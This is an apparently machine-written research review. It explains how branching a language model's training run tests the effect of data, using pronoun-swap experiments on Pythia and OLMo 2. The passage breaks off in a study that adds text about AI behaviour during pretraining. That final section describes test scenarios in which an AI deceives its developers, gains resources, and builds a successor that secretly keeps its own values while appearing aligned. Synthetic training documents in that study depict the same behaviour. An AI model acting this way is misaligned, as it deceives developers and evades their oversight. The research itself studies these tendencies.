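# Changing the data partway through training: experiments on how and when language models acquire dispositions

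## How a training run is branched to test the effect of data

A large language model gets its behaviour from training on text. Developers start with random weights, the model's numerical parameters, and adjust them step by step so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens. The trained model has knowledge and skills, and also dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as gender stereotyping, refusing harmful requests or choosing deceptive actions. Researchers want to know which data produced a given disposition, and whether other data later in training could still have changed it.

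To test fairly directly how data affects a model, researchers take a copy of the model saved partway through training, change the data that came next, train again from that point, and compare the result with a run on the original data. How much the comparison can show depends on where in training it starts and how exactly the researchers can restore the original conditions.

### The stages of training

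*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence of training stages for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other general text. Midtraining keeps the same next-token objective but uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, so that it can handle longer texts. Post-training turns the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers.

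The boundaries between these stages are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase that keeps some general pretraining text, and reserves "continued pretraining" for a complete switch to specialised data. "Continued pretraining" can also mean any further next-token training of an existing checkpoint on documents, and this wider sense is more useful for comparing experiments across stages.

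### What a clean restart needs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, along with tools that reconstruct exactly which text each model saw at each step. In an early example of branching, they started from a checkpoint and repeated the end of training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones.

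A faithful restart requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. Most developers train with a variant of Adam, an algorithm that sizes each step using running averages of recent gradients (the direction and strength of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error) and of their squares. These averages make up the optimizer state. If researchers discard it, the first steps after the restart differ from those of the original run, though the difference may not last. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compared training a 405-million-parameter model on 40 billion further tokens with and without its saved state. The two runs diverged slightly at first and ended at similar loss (the measure of prediction error). With the usual averaging coefficients of 0.9 and 0.95, less than 1% of the saved values remains after 100 steps, so a long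 branch can probably do without them. Some branches in this literature last only 150 steps, and for those the state is worth restoring.

The learning rate matters more, because it scales every adjustment to the weights and developers vary it on a schedule. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it climbs to a peak over the first 2,000 steps and then declines to a tenth of that peak, so the same document tends to move the weights further near the peak than near the end. Raising the rate again at a restart, known as re-warming, also harms the model. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), re-warming worsened the loss even of models that kept training on the same dataset, and they did not appear to recover. Anyone who re-warms a branch with new data and compares it with the original run, which was not re-warmed, will therefore mistake some of this damage for an effect of the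 data. If re-warming is unavoidable, the control branch has to be re-warmed too.

The evidence for holding data order constant is more mixed. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn, then trained simple classifiers on its internal activations. The classifiers could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy on synthetic data, and still with about 63% accuracy after the model had made 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on data in four different orders and found differences in training stability, though the gaps narrowed at larger model sizes. On the other hand, Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in training had little influence on whether a model memorised it word for word. Order evidently affects some properties of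 a model much more than others. Where the original order is on record, keeping it takes little effort and means researchers don't have to guess whether order matters for the property they are studying.

### The procedure and the effect it estimates

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the method a general notation. M(t−1) and M(t) are successive checkpoints, and D(t) is the data batch between them. "Batch" here means all the text the model trains on between the two checkpoints, in order, which may be several million documents. F is a measure of behaviour, such as accuracy on a set of test items.

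The researchers first choose items on which M(t) shows the behaviour. They search D(t) for documents they think contribute to it, and edit or replace those documents to make an altered batch, D′(t). Then they return to M(t−1), restore the optimizer state, learning rate and schedule, and train on D′(t), keeping every unaltered document in its original place. This produces the counterfactual checkpoint M′(t), an estimate of what the model would have been if it had seen the altered batch instead. The runs on D(t) and D′(t) are two branches, meaning continuations from a shared checkpoint that differ in one chosen respect. Finally, the researchers apply F to both checkpoints.

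Because even identical reruns come out slightly different on distributed hardware, Nadkarni and colleagues repeat each branch three to five times. The estimated causal effect is a difference of means:

effect = mean F(M′(t)) − mean F(M(t))

This is an instance of a standard quantity in causal inference. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) write it as E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], the expected difference in the outcome Y between a choice a and an alternative a′. They include the training data mixture among the choices it applies to.

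One experiment in *Rewriting History* used OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters, and 424 multiple-choice science questions from the SciQ dataset. The model first answered these questions correctly at step 2,500 and continued to do so until step 10,000. The researchers used a keyword search to find the documents most relevant to the questions in the batch of training text between steps 2,000 and 2,500. They replaced these documents, about 15% of the batch, with less relevant ones. Mean accuracy on the questions over three runs was 89.8% after training on the original batch and 48.3% after training on the altered one, an effect of −41.5 percentage points.

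The researchers chose only questions that the original checkpoint answered correctly, yet after retraining on the same text, the model answered only 89.8% of them correctly. The control therefore has to be a fresh branch as well, because a comparison with the original checkpoint would include this loss and put the effect near −52 points.

The effect is large, but the replaced documents were not the sole cause of the model's success. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%, so the altered branch retained a good part of what the original had learned. Nadkarni and colleagues saw the same pattern with simple facts such as capital cities. They removed from the batch every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, for instance "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a comparable baseline, depending on the model and the checkpoint. Some of the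 knowledge may have come from earlier batches or from chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. The learning disappeared only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

A causal effect in this sense is a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change in the data. The behaviour need not disappear, and it can have other causes. If two sets of documents were each enough to produce it, removing only one would show no effect.

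The estimate is also relative to what the researchers put in place of the original text. Replacing whole documents changes word frequencies and subject matter along with the property of interest. Editing a few tokens avoids most of this but may have too weak an effect to detect. Nadkarni and colleagues tested the fact-removal branches on all the items they had not targeted, and accuracy barely changed. This is decent evidence against a general loss of ability, but weaker evidence about which property of the replaced documents was responsible for the effect, because GPT-5 rated only 10% to 61% of sampled matched documents, depending on the dataset and search method, as containing enough information to answer the question.

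### Training from scratch, and correlation

Researchers can also test the effect of data by training two models from the beginning on different corpora, but this takes much more compute than a branch that is short or starts late. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the initial pretraining took about 44 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, while midtraining, with its evaluations, took about a day and a half. Frauen and colleagues note that fully retraining a model for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible. However, a branch that leaves the main run early and continues to the end takes nearly as much compute as training a new model.

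Separate runs also differ in ways unrelated to the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models that share a data recipe by which jailbreak template (a fixed wording meant to get past a model's refusals) works best on each. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed of post-training, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for models from separate pretraining runs. A researcher who trained one model on each of two corpora could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the corpus. Branches from a shared checkpoint have the same earlier history, which removes this problem from the comparison. However, the result may not hold for a model from another pretraining run, no matter how many times the branch is repeated from that checkpoint.

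Training from scratch estimates the effect of a kind of text over the whole of training, including effects that build up slowly from the first step, while a branch estimates its effect at one point, given what the model has already learned. If a disposition comes from sparse but steady exposure across trillions of tokens, a short branch may show almost no effect even though the data mattered. Nadkarni and colleagues caution that their branches, all run between early checkpoints, support only limited conclusions about the fully pretrained model.

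Correlational studies take less compute than branching a training run. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the entities in a trivia question had appeared in the text seen by each Pythia checkpoint, and compared the counts with accuracy. A correlation emerged after about 45% of training in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, but was largely absent in smaller models. Such studies can cover an entire corpus and are a good source of hypotheses. But common topics often differ from rare ones in many other ways, any of which might make the questions easier. In an example from Frauen and colleagues, a system sends harder queries to a larger model, so the raw records may make that model look worse than the smaller one. Branching avoids this problem because the researchers decide which text changes.

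### Three meanings of "fixed"

Branching can also address the question of timing, but people who ask when a disposition becomes fixed may mean quite different things.

They may mean that later data can no longer change the disposition. A late intervention tests this by training a branch from a late checkpoint on data aimed at the disposition. If F moves, the disposition could still change at that point. If F does not move, the conclusion is weaker, because more text or better-chosen text might have moved it. Liu and colleagues come close to such a test, although they studied coding skill rather than a disposition. They introduced code at various points in the training of models with 70 and 160 million parameters, and found that a larger share of code did not make up for a later start. Starting at 42 billion tokens with 10% code worked better than starting at 63 billion with 20% or at 84 billion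 with 30%. Training ended at 128 billion tokens, so the later starts should have delivered more code in total, roughly 13 billion tokens against 9 billion, and a shortage of code cannot explain the result. Liu and colleagues suggest a "plasticity window" after which the model adapts less readily. However, the learning rate was also falling throughout, which could produce much the same pattern.

"Fixed" may instead mean that the disposition persists through ordinary later training that does not target it. To test persistence, researchers give both branches the same further training and measure how much of the earlier difference remains. The result depends on the content of that training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers instilled compassion for animals in a model during midtraining. Later training for helpfulness eroded it, while training on code preserved it, and this held across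 two datasets and two training methods. A disposition can thus persist simply because the later data has little bearing on it, and a short run of training on text that targets it might still remove it.

The remaining possibility is that the early data shapes how the model responds to later training. To test this, researchers need to give both branches identical further training, then subtract the change in F in the control from the change in F in the altered branch. Liu and colleagues made part of this comparison. They midtrained a one-billion-parameter model on a mixture with 20% code, kept a control on web text alone, and fine-tuned both on Python. The loss on Python afterwards was 1.89 for the model midtrained with code and 2.17 for the control. A gap after fine-tuning could have existed beforehand, so researchers have to measure both branches before the further training as well as after.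 Their comparison of internal activations in the 70-million-parameter model is more informative, because it showed that fine-tuning changed the final layer less if the model had already seen code in midtraining. In the extreme case, two branches score alike on every test at one stage and then diverge under the same later training. The altered data then had a latent effect, which researchers would have missed if they had stopped at M′(t).

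## Swapping gendered pronouns late in Pythia and early in OLMo 2

The branching method goes back to a 2023 experiment on gender stereotypes, in which Biderman and colleagues swapped gendered pronouns in the data late in Pythia's training. Gender stereotyping is a convenient disposition to start with because even a small model with no post-training tends to link some occupations with "he" and others with "she", and a program can find and replace a handful of words in the text that probably teaches it to do so. Two years later, Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower version of the same edit near the beginning of OLMo 2's training. Comparing the late edit with the early one gives a first indication of whether a disposition gets harder to change as pretraining goes on.

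### Retraining the last part of Pythia

The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of roughly 2.1 million tokens each. Biderman and colleagues took four of the models (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and loaded each one's checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end of training. They then repeated the rest of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They also did this with the 1.4-billion-parameter model starting 63 billion tokens (21%) before the end.

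Biderman and colleagues compared the results with those of the original finished models. This comparison does not exaggerate the effect the way it would have in the SciQ experiment, because they did not select items by how the original models had answered them. However, they describe only one retrained model per condition, so we cannot tell how much identical reruns would have differed.

Two details of the training schedule should have made the bias harder to shift. Pythia's learning rate declines to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, so each altered document changed the weights relatively little. The models had also very probably already trained on the same passages with the original pronouns. All four were "deduplicated" versions, trained on a copy of the Pile (a public collection of English text) with near-duplicate documents removed. This copy holds about 207 billion tokens,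 so the models went through it roughly one and a half times, and the last 63 billion tokens of training all fall in the second pass.

### Measuring stereotypes with WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs

The Pythia experiment used two benchmarks, and what the results mean depends a good deal on how the benchmarks work.

WinoBias consists of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. Its designers built it to test coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a pro-stereotypical sentence, the pronoun has the gender that people usually associate with the occupation it refers to, and in an anti-stereotypical sentence it has the other gender. A system without gender bias should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

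Biderman and colleagues turned this into a multiple-choice question, using only the pro-stereotypical sentences. One of their examples is "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." They then ask the model whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The sentence doesn't indicate the librarian's gender, so the model can rely only on its associations. The researchers take the pronoun with the higher log probability as the model's answer, and in this example they count "her" as stereotypical. The score is the share of stereotypical answers, so it is 1 for a model that always follows the stereotype and 0.5 for one with no bias.

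CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other, as in the invented example "The surgeon washed his hands" and "The surgeon washed her hands". The original version was for masked language models, which fill in gaps in a sentence, whereas Pythia predicts text from left to right. Biderman and colleagues therefore calculated the perplexity of each whole sentence, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. They reported the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyping sentence had the lower perplexity. If neither kind of sentence tended to be more probable, the score would be around 50%. They used only the gender items from a 2022 revision of the English sentences, which was meant to fix problems other researchers had found in the original set.

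### Results by model size

On WinoBias, the share of stereotypical answers fell in every retrained model. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, it fell below 0.5 over the 21 billion altered tokens, so the model went from favoring stereotypical pronouns to favoring anti-stereotypical ones.

The CrowS-Pairs score also fell at every size, after both the 7% and the 21% interventions. The reduction was clearest in the larger models, which had been more biased before the swap. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up correlations in their training text, and so both learn more bias and respond more to the swap. This is plausible, but their results on the two benchmarks differ on whether larger models are more biased. For WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less pro-stereotypical bias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations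 and pronouns. Four model sizes with one pretraining run at each are too few to rely much on the trend.

A model that had become worse at language would also drift towards 0.5 on WinoBias, and so look less biased. To check for this, Biderman and colleagues tested the models on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They found no major drop in accuracy after the swap, so a general loss of language ability is unlikely to explain the results.

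LAMBADA would probably not reveal narrower damage, such as a loss of the ability to use "he" and "his" where they belong. Training on 21 billion tokens with hardly any masculine pronouns very likely harmed that ability. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, released the retrained 1.4-billion-parameter model with a recommendation to use it only for studying how gendered pronouns influence language models. The swap is therefore a rather crude way to make a useful model fairer, but this doesn't count against it as an experiment.

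The reliability of CrowS-Pairs is a bigger worry. The score moved up and down noticeably during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the models' bias was really changing or the benchmark was unreliable. The consistent direction of the results helps somewhat, since the score fell in all five comparisons with an original model. If the comparisons were independent, noise alone would produce this about once in 32 attempts. They are not quite independent, because they use the same sentences and two of them share a control, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

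### Occupations, or pronouns in general?

Every swap in the Pythia experiment changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and the swaps applied to all the text, not only to passages about occupations. The altered text therefore taught the models at least two things: that movers and surgeons go with "she" as readily as librarians do, and that "she" is now much more common than "he" in general. Only the first concerns stereotypes about occupations.

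Models have a general preference of this sort anyway. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tested language models on sentences that make sense with either a masculine or a feminine word and contain no other words with strong gender associations. Most of the models still gave one version more probability than the other. Quite possibly, the swap changed this background preference and left the occupational stereotypes largely unchanged.

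A little arithmetic shows what the WinoBias score can and can't rule out. Suppose that half of the questions concern stereotypically female occupations and half concern stereotypically male ones. Let pF be the share of the female-stereotyped questions on which the model answers "her", and pM the share of the male-stereotyped questions on which it does so. Then

score = 0.5 + (pF − pM) / 2

If a model answers "her" on 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, it scores 0.75. If training then makes "her" more probable everywhere by the same amount, the model might choose it for 100% of the first group and 90% of the second. The score would fall to 0.55, as if training had removed almost all the bias. But the model may still give "her" a far higher probability for a librarian than for a mover. A model that always answered "her" would score exactly 0.5, the same as a model with no bias.

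So the drops in score at the smaller sizes are weak evidence that the link between occupation and gender had changed. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's score below 0.5 is better evidence. If the questions are split evenly between stereotypically male and female occupations, a model has to choose "her" more often for movers than for librarians to score below 0.5, and an equal push towards "her" on every occupation would not normally produce that. If most of the questions were about stereotypically male occupations, a blanket preference for "her" could also take the score below 0.5. The push towards "her" may have been stronger for movers because the model gave "she" a lower probability for them, which would make the prediction error larger and so change the weights more.

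CrowS-Pairs has a similar weakness. A model that has stopped predicting "his" will assign a higher probability to "The surgeon washed her hands" than to the same sentence with "his", whatever it has learned about surgeons. The same general shift would raise the measured bias on a pair about a nurse, so the net effect depends on the mix of pairs.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by swapping in both directions. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an older technique called counterfactual data augmentation, which keeps the original text and adds a copy with the genders reversed. If the corpus contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen", it also gets "the man cleaned the kitchen". Nothing in the augmented corpus would teach a model to favor one gender overall or to associate kitchens with either one.

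Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, used two-way swaps on BERT, a masked language model from 2018. They trained 25 copies for two million steps each, with different random starting weights and data orders. They then trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on text in which a program had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. To measure bias, they built a coreference system on top of each copy and calculated how strongly it favoured one gender for each of 60 occupations. They then correlated these values with the occupations' gender balance in US labour statistics.

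If a model shifted equally towards "she" on every occupation, the correlation would stay the same, so any change in it must come from differences between occupations. The mean correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy barely changed. This supports the view that late changes to pronouns can weaken the occupational association itself, at least in BERT.

The copies that saw swapped text trained for 50,000 more steps than the copies that didn't, and there was no control group with 50,000 more steps of ordinary text. The extra training probably explains little of the drop, since it is only 2.5% more, but the design that Biderman and colleagues introduced with Pythia rules out this explanation by replaying the original data in its original order.

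On the other hand, Sellam and colleagues had 25 copies that differed only in their random seed, so they could see how much results vary between runs. Before any swapping, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies, and most of them improved with the swapped text. The Pythia experiment has only one run of each size. Pythia runs may vary just as much, so the size of the effect in one run is weak evidence of its size in another.

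Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new copies from scratch on the swapped text. These copies had a mean correlation of 0.192, compared with an estimate of 0.256 for the copies that saw swapped text only at the end, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). Going by the averages, a late intervention lasting 50,000 steps achieved about 70% of the reduction that came from swapping pronouns throughout two million steps. If early exposure to stereotyped text had fixed the association in place, the late intervention should have done much worse.

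### A narrower edit early in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues also used WinoBias but adapted it differently. They give the model a sentence such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," ask which profession the pronoun refers to, and take the profession with the higher log probability as the answer. The dataset has 783 pairs of sentences, and the sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun's gender. Bias is the model's accuracy on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus its accuracy on the anti-stereotypical ones.

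This version is much less sensitive to the overall frequency of pronouns, because the pronoun is already in the sentence and the model chooses between professions. A general preference for "she" over "he" has no obvious way to influence that choice.

The researchers selected sentence pairs on which the model gave the right answer for the pro-stereotypical sentence and the wrong one for the anti-stereotypical sentence. They ran separate experiments for male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions. For the male-stereotyped professions, they searched the batch of training text just before the checkpoint at which the model had shown the bias for documents that mentioned any of these professions, and changed every masculine pronoun in those documents to a feminine one. For the female-stereotyped professions, they did the reverse. They used a grammatical parser to resolve ambiguous cases,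 so that "his book" became "her book" but "the book was his" became "the book was hers".

The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the altered text from step 5,500 to 6,000, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so from step 2,000 to 2,150. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each condition three times, including the control, which used the original text.

| Model | Professions | Direction of swap | Sentence pairs selected | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
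|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Male-stereotyped | Masculine to feminine | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Female-stereotyped | Feminine to masculine | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Male-stereotyped | Masculine to feminine | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Female-stereotyped | Feminine to masculine | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four experiments. The smaller OLMo 2 model was more biased than the larger one, and its bias also fell further. In Pythia, by contrast, the larger models responded more. However, the smaller OLMo 2 model trained on altered text for more than three times as many steps, and later in its training, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

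The experiments on female-stereotyped professions add the most to what Pythia had shown, because the bias went down even though the altered text was more masculine than the original. Neither a general shift towards feminine pronouns nor one towards masculine pronouns can explain both this result and the one for male-stereotyped professions. In both cases, the model saw certain professions with pronouns that went against the stereotype. Fewer than one token in a hundred was changed, and the effect appeared after only 150 steps in the larger model.

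The edit was still broader than the hypothesis, because Nadkarni and colleagues did not check whether a pronoun referred to the person with the profession. If a document mentioned a developer and then described his brother, the edit changed the brother's "he" to "she" as well. The model may have learned from the direct link between "developer" and "she", or from documents about software now containing more women in general. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that changes only the pronouns referring to the professional, and perhaps another that changes only the rest.

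The small number of test items is also a limitation, especially for the larger model. With 18 sentence pairs, one changed answer moves accuracy on one set of sentences by more than 5 points. The three runs per condition help separate the effect from retraining noise, but all use the same 18 pairs and start from the same checkpoint.

The selection method also guarantees a very large bias at the original checkpoint after the batch, because the researchers kept only pairs on which that checkpoint had shown bias. Some of its answers will have been close calls that could change if the model simply trained on the same batch again. The control branches guard against this because they start from the same place and are tested on the same pairs. The controls don't show whether the model became less biased in general. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested untargeted items in their study of facts, but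 their account of the pronoun experiment includes no such check on other professions.

### How much of what a model has learned comes from the latest batch

The experiments on facts in the same work are a reason not to conclude from these results that the models' bias came from the text the researchers altered. In those experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues tried to measure how much the latest batch of text had contributed.

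The researchers used ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital city and Paris. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence, like "The capital city of France is", and ranked the candidate answers by probability. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got it right, provided that it stayed right until step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger. This condition reduces the risk of counting lucky guesses.

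Replacing every document in the preceding batch that contained both the subject and the object left accuracy 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. If those documents had been the only reason the model went from wrong to right, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. So the co-occurrences in that batch were only part of the reason the model learned these facts.

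Replacing the documents with ones that expressed the same kind of relation between other names had a similar effect to replacing them with unrelated documents. This suggests that the model needed to see the particular pair of names, and that more examples of other capital cities would not have made up for their absence.

Learning disappeared only when the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned either name, which made up between 28% and 53% of the tokens in the batch. Replacing this much text changes so many other things that it is difficult to tell which part of the missing text was responsible.

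Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse, choosing facts that the model would learn in the next batch and moving documents with both names into the current one. Accuracy rose well above the baseline but did not reach 100%, even though the original model answered all of these questions correctly one checkpoint later. The same approach worked on the SciQ science questions, with a keyword search to find the relevant documents. In the larger model, accuracy on questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. So a batch of relevant text can make the model learn much of this earlier, but the rest required something else in the following batch or simply more training.

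If a single batch explains only part of how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, it very probably explains even less of how a model learns a gender stereotype. That fact may appear in relatively few documents, whereas pronouns appear with occupations throughout the corpus. The Pythia models had already seen about 279 billion tokens of text with ordinary pronouns when Biderman and colleagues began swapping them.

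The pronoun experiments also test something different from the fact-removal experiments. Removing documents about Paris and France takes away evidence but leaves the model with what it had already learned, while changing "he" to "she" adds evidence against what it had learned. A fall in bias after the swap would show that new text can change the association, but not how much the original text contributed to it. To measure that, researchers would have to do something like replace the relevant documents with ones that contain no gendered pronouns.

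### Comparing the early and late interventions

The main Pythia intervention and the OLMo 2 interventions appear to have similar relative doses, meaning the tokens in the altered segment as a share of all the tokens the model had seen before it. The main Pythia intervention altered 21 billion tokens after the model had seen 279 billion, a relative dose of about 7.5%. The OLMo 2 interventions lasted only a few hundred steps, but if every step contained the same number of tokens, their relative doses were 7.5% for the larger model and 9.1% for the smaller one. The longer Pythia intervention had a relative dose of about 27%.

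Swapping pronouns in segments of broadly similar relative size reduced measured gender bias in both models, after 2,000 steps in OLMo 2 and after 93% of pretraining in Pythia. The BERT results are consistent with this. None of these results shows a point in pretraining after which contrary text stops having an effect. If "fixed" means that later data can no longer change a disposition, then gender bias in these models was not fixed, even very late in pretraining.

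It could still have become harder to change. The experiments can't show whether it did, because they differ in model family, in how much of the text the researchers edited, in the learning rate and in the version of WinoBias. To find out, researchers could make the same edit at several checkpoints of one training run, with the same amount of altered text and the same learning rate each time. In Pythia, the 21% intervention started earlier than the 7% one and also contained three times as much altered text. Either could explain a difference between their results, and the two can be compared at only one model size.

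Neither experiment measured whether the effect lasted. In Pythia, training ended with the altered text. In OLMo 2, Nadkarni and colleagues tested the models right after the altered batch, although the rest of the original training data was available. They could fairly easily have continued training both the altered and the control branches on this ordinary text for another few thousand steps to see whether the gap between them closed. There is good reason to think it might, because the ordinary text contains the same stereotyped pronouns that produced the original bias.

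The nearest evidence comes from older work on BERT. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied counterfactual data augmentation during pretraining and then fine-tuned the model on separate tasks. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, the correlation between the model's judgements and the real gender balance of professions was 0.56 without the altered text and 0.06 with it, though the second figure varied a lot between fine-tuning runs. When the task was to predict people's professions from online biographies, the measure of bias was 0.29 without the altered text and 0.32 with it, so the benefit was either lost or never extended to this task.

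Webster and colleagues conclude that gendered correlations are less likely to return during fine-tuning if the pretraining was altered. Judging by the biographies, this seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. The biographies are real text about real people, with some professions mostly male and others mostly female, so a model can easily relearn the association from them.

The pronoun experiments also leave open whether the swap had any latent effect. An altered model and its control might respond differently to the same post-training, including training meant to reduce stereotypes, even if they had scored the same beforehand. The researchers did not test for this, and none of the models was trained to be an assistant. The models chose between two pronouns or two professions, or assigned probabilities to sentences someone else had written. It is uncertain how far a change in these results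 would carry over to the text a model writes for a user.

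## Adding text about AI behaviour at three stages of a 6.9B model's training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed what a model learned from its training text about AI systems, rather than about people as in the pronoun experiments. They prompted the model to act as an AI and measured how often it chose to do things like deceive its developers. They added the text about AI at three stages of training and gave every model the same post-training, so the experiment also shows how much of the effect remained once the models had become assistants.

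### How text about AI could affect an AI's behaviour

A pretraining corpus contains a lot of text about AI, from novels in which machines turn against people to research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. When a developer prompts the trained model with "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what an AI assistant would do. If most of the AI systems in its training text behave badly, it may give bad behaviour a high probability. Because a model acts by producing the text it predicts, it would then behave badly too. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions.

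They define a model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws on when it acts as a particular persona. They hypothesise that descriptions of AI systems shape this prior for the "AI assistant" persona. Text about well-behaved AI systems should make a model better behaved, and text about badly behaved ones should make it worse. For this to happen, the model only needs to have learned what AI systems typically do, and it doesn't need goals of its own.

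### The scenarios and the documents

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published texts on AI safety. The misaligned action is meant to have some practical appeal. For example, it might help an AI stay in operation or gain resources, which would be useful for almost any goal.

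In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, even if this means giving up its own preferences, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values but appear aligned to evaluators. The idea came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in which a system called Agent-4 faces much the same decision.

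The 2,671 Article questions draw on *AI 2027*, blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, and the 1,503 Textbook questions draw on ten chapters of an AI safety textbook. Tice and colleagues produced training documents to match only the Article questions, and used the Textbook questions to check whether the effect extended to scenarios without matching documents.

For each Article question, a group of language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The instructions required each document to make clear that the AI had decided on its action, attribute the decision to the AI's preferences and propensities, and explain why it would not do the alternative, without repeating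 the wording of the answer options. For the successor scenario, for example, the AI passes on its developers' goals in one textbook chapter and secretly preserves its own values in the counterpart chapter. The full collection has nearly 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues estimate that producing a similar one would cost $4,000 to $8,000.

They put each question to a model in eight formats, including both orders of the two options, and averaged the results. To check that the intended answers were clear, they also tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose. Because the intended answers are so obvious to a capable model, the questions suit small models but are a poor test of subtle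 misalignment.

### Four models trained from scratch

The main experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format.

The unfiltered model, trained on the ordinary data, chose the misaligned action on 45% of the Article questions and 40% of the Textbook questions. Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the filtered model's data, and its rates were 31% and 22%. The other two models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The rates were 51% and 40% with misalignment documents, and 9% and 6% with alignment documents.

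The alignment documents had a much clearer effect than the misalignment documents, which made no difference to scores on the Textbook questions. A model that guessed or always picked the first option would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect weak preferences more than a settled tendency. The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias towards one position in the list. But neither guessing nor position bias can produce a score of 9%.

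The filtering result is hard to interpret. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including any document with a term like "large language models" or the name of a major AI company, whether or not it described bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues then repeated some of the remaining text to keep the corpus the same size. The lower rates suggest that ordinary text about AI makes models more misaligned on this test, but they don't show which part of that text is responsible.

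### Moving the documents to later stages

To find out when the documents have the most effect, Tice and colleagues compared three ways of adding them:

- Throughout training, with about 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.
- In midtraining only, with about 500 million synthetic tokens.
- In continued pretraining after midtraining, which lasted a billion tokens. Half of these were synthetic and half were text replayed from midtraining.

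The two later interventions used the same 500-million-token mix. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The figures after post-training come from prompts that contain only the question and instructions on how to answer.

| Documents added | Stage | Base model, Article | Base model, Textbook | After post-training, Article | After post-training, Textbook |
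|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| None (AI text filtered out) | – | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
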